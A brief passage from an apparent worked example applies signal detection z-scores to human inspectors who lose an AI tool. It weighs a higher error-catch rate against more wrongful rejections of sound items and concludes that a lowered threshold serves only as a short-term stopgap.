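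z(H) = 0.856 + z(0.20) ≈ 0.856 − 0.842 = 0.014, so H ≈ 50.6%

They would catch more than twice as many errors without extra training, but would wrongly reject 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50. A company might accept that for a few days while it repaired the AI, but if the AI were unavailable for months, the wrong rejections would make this a poor substitute for practice.
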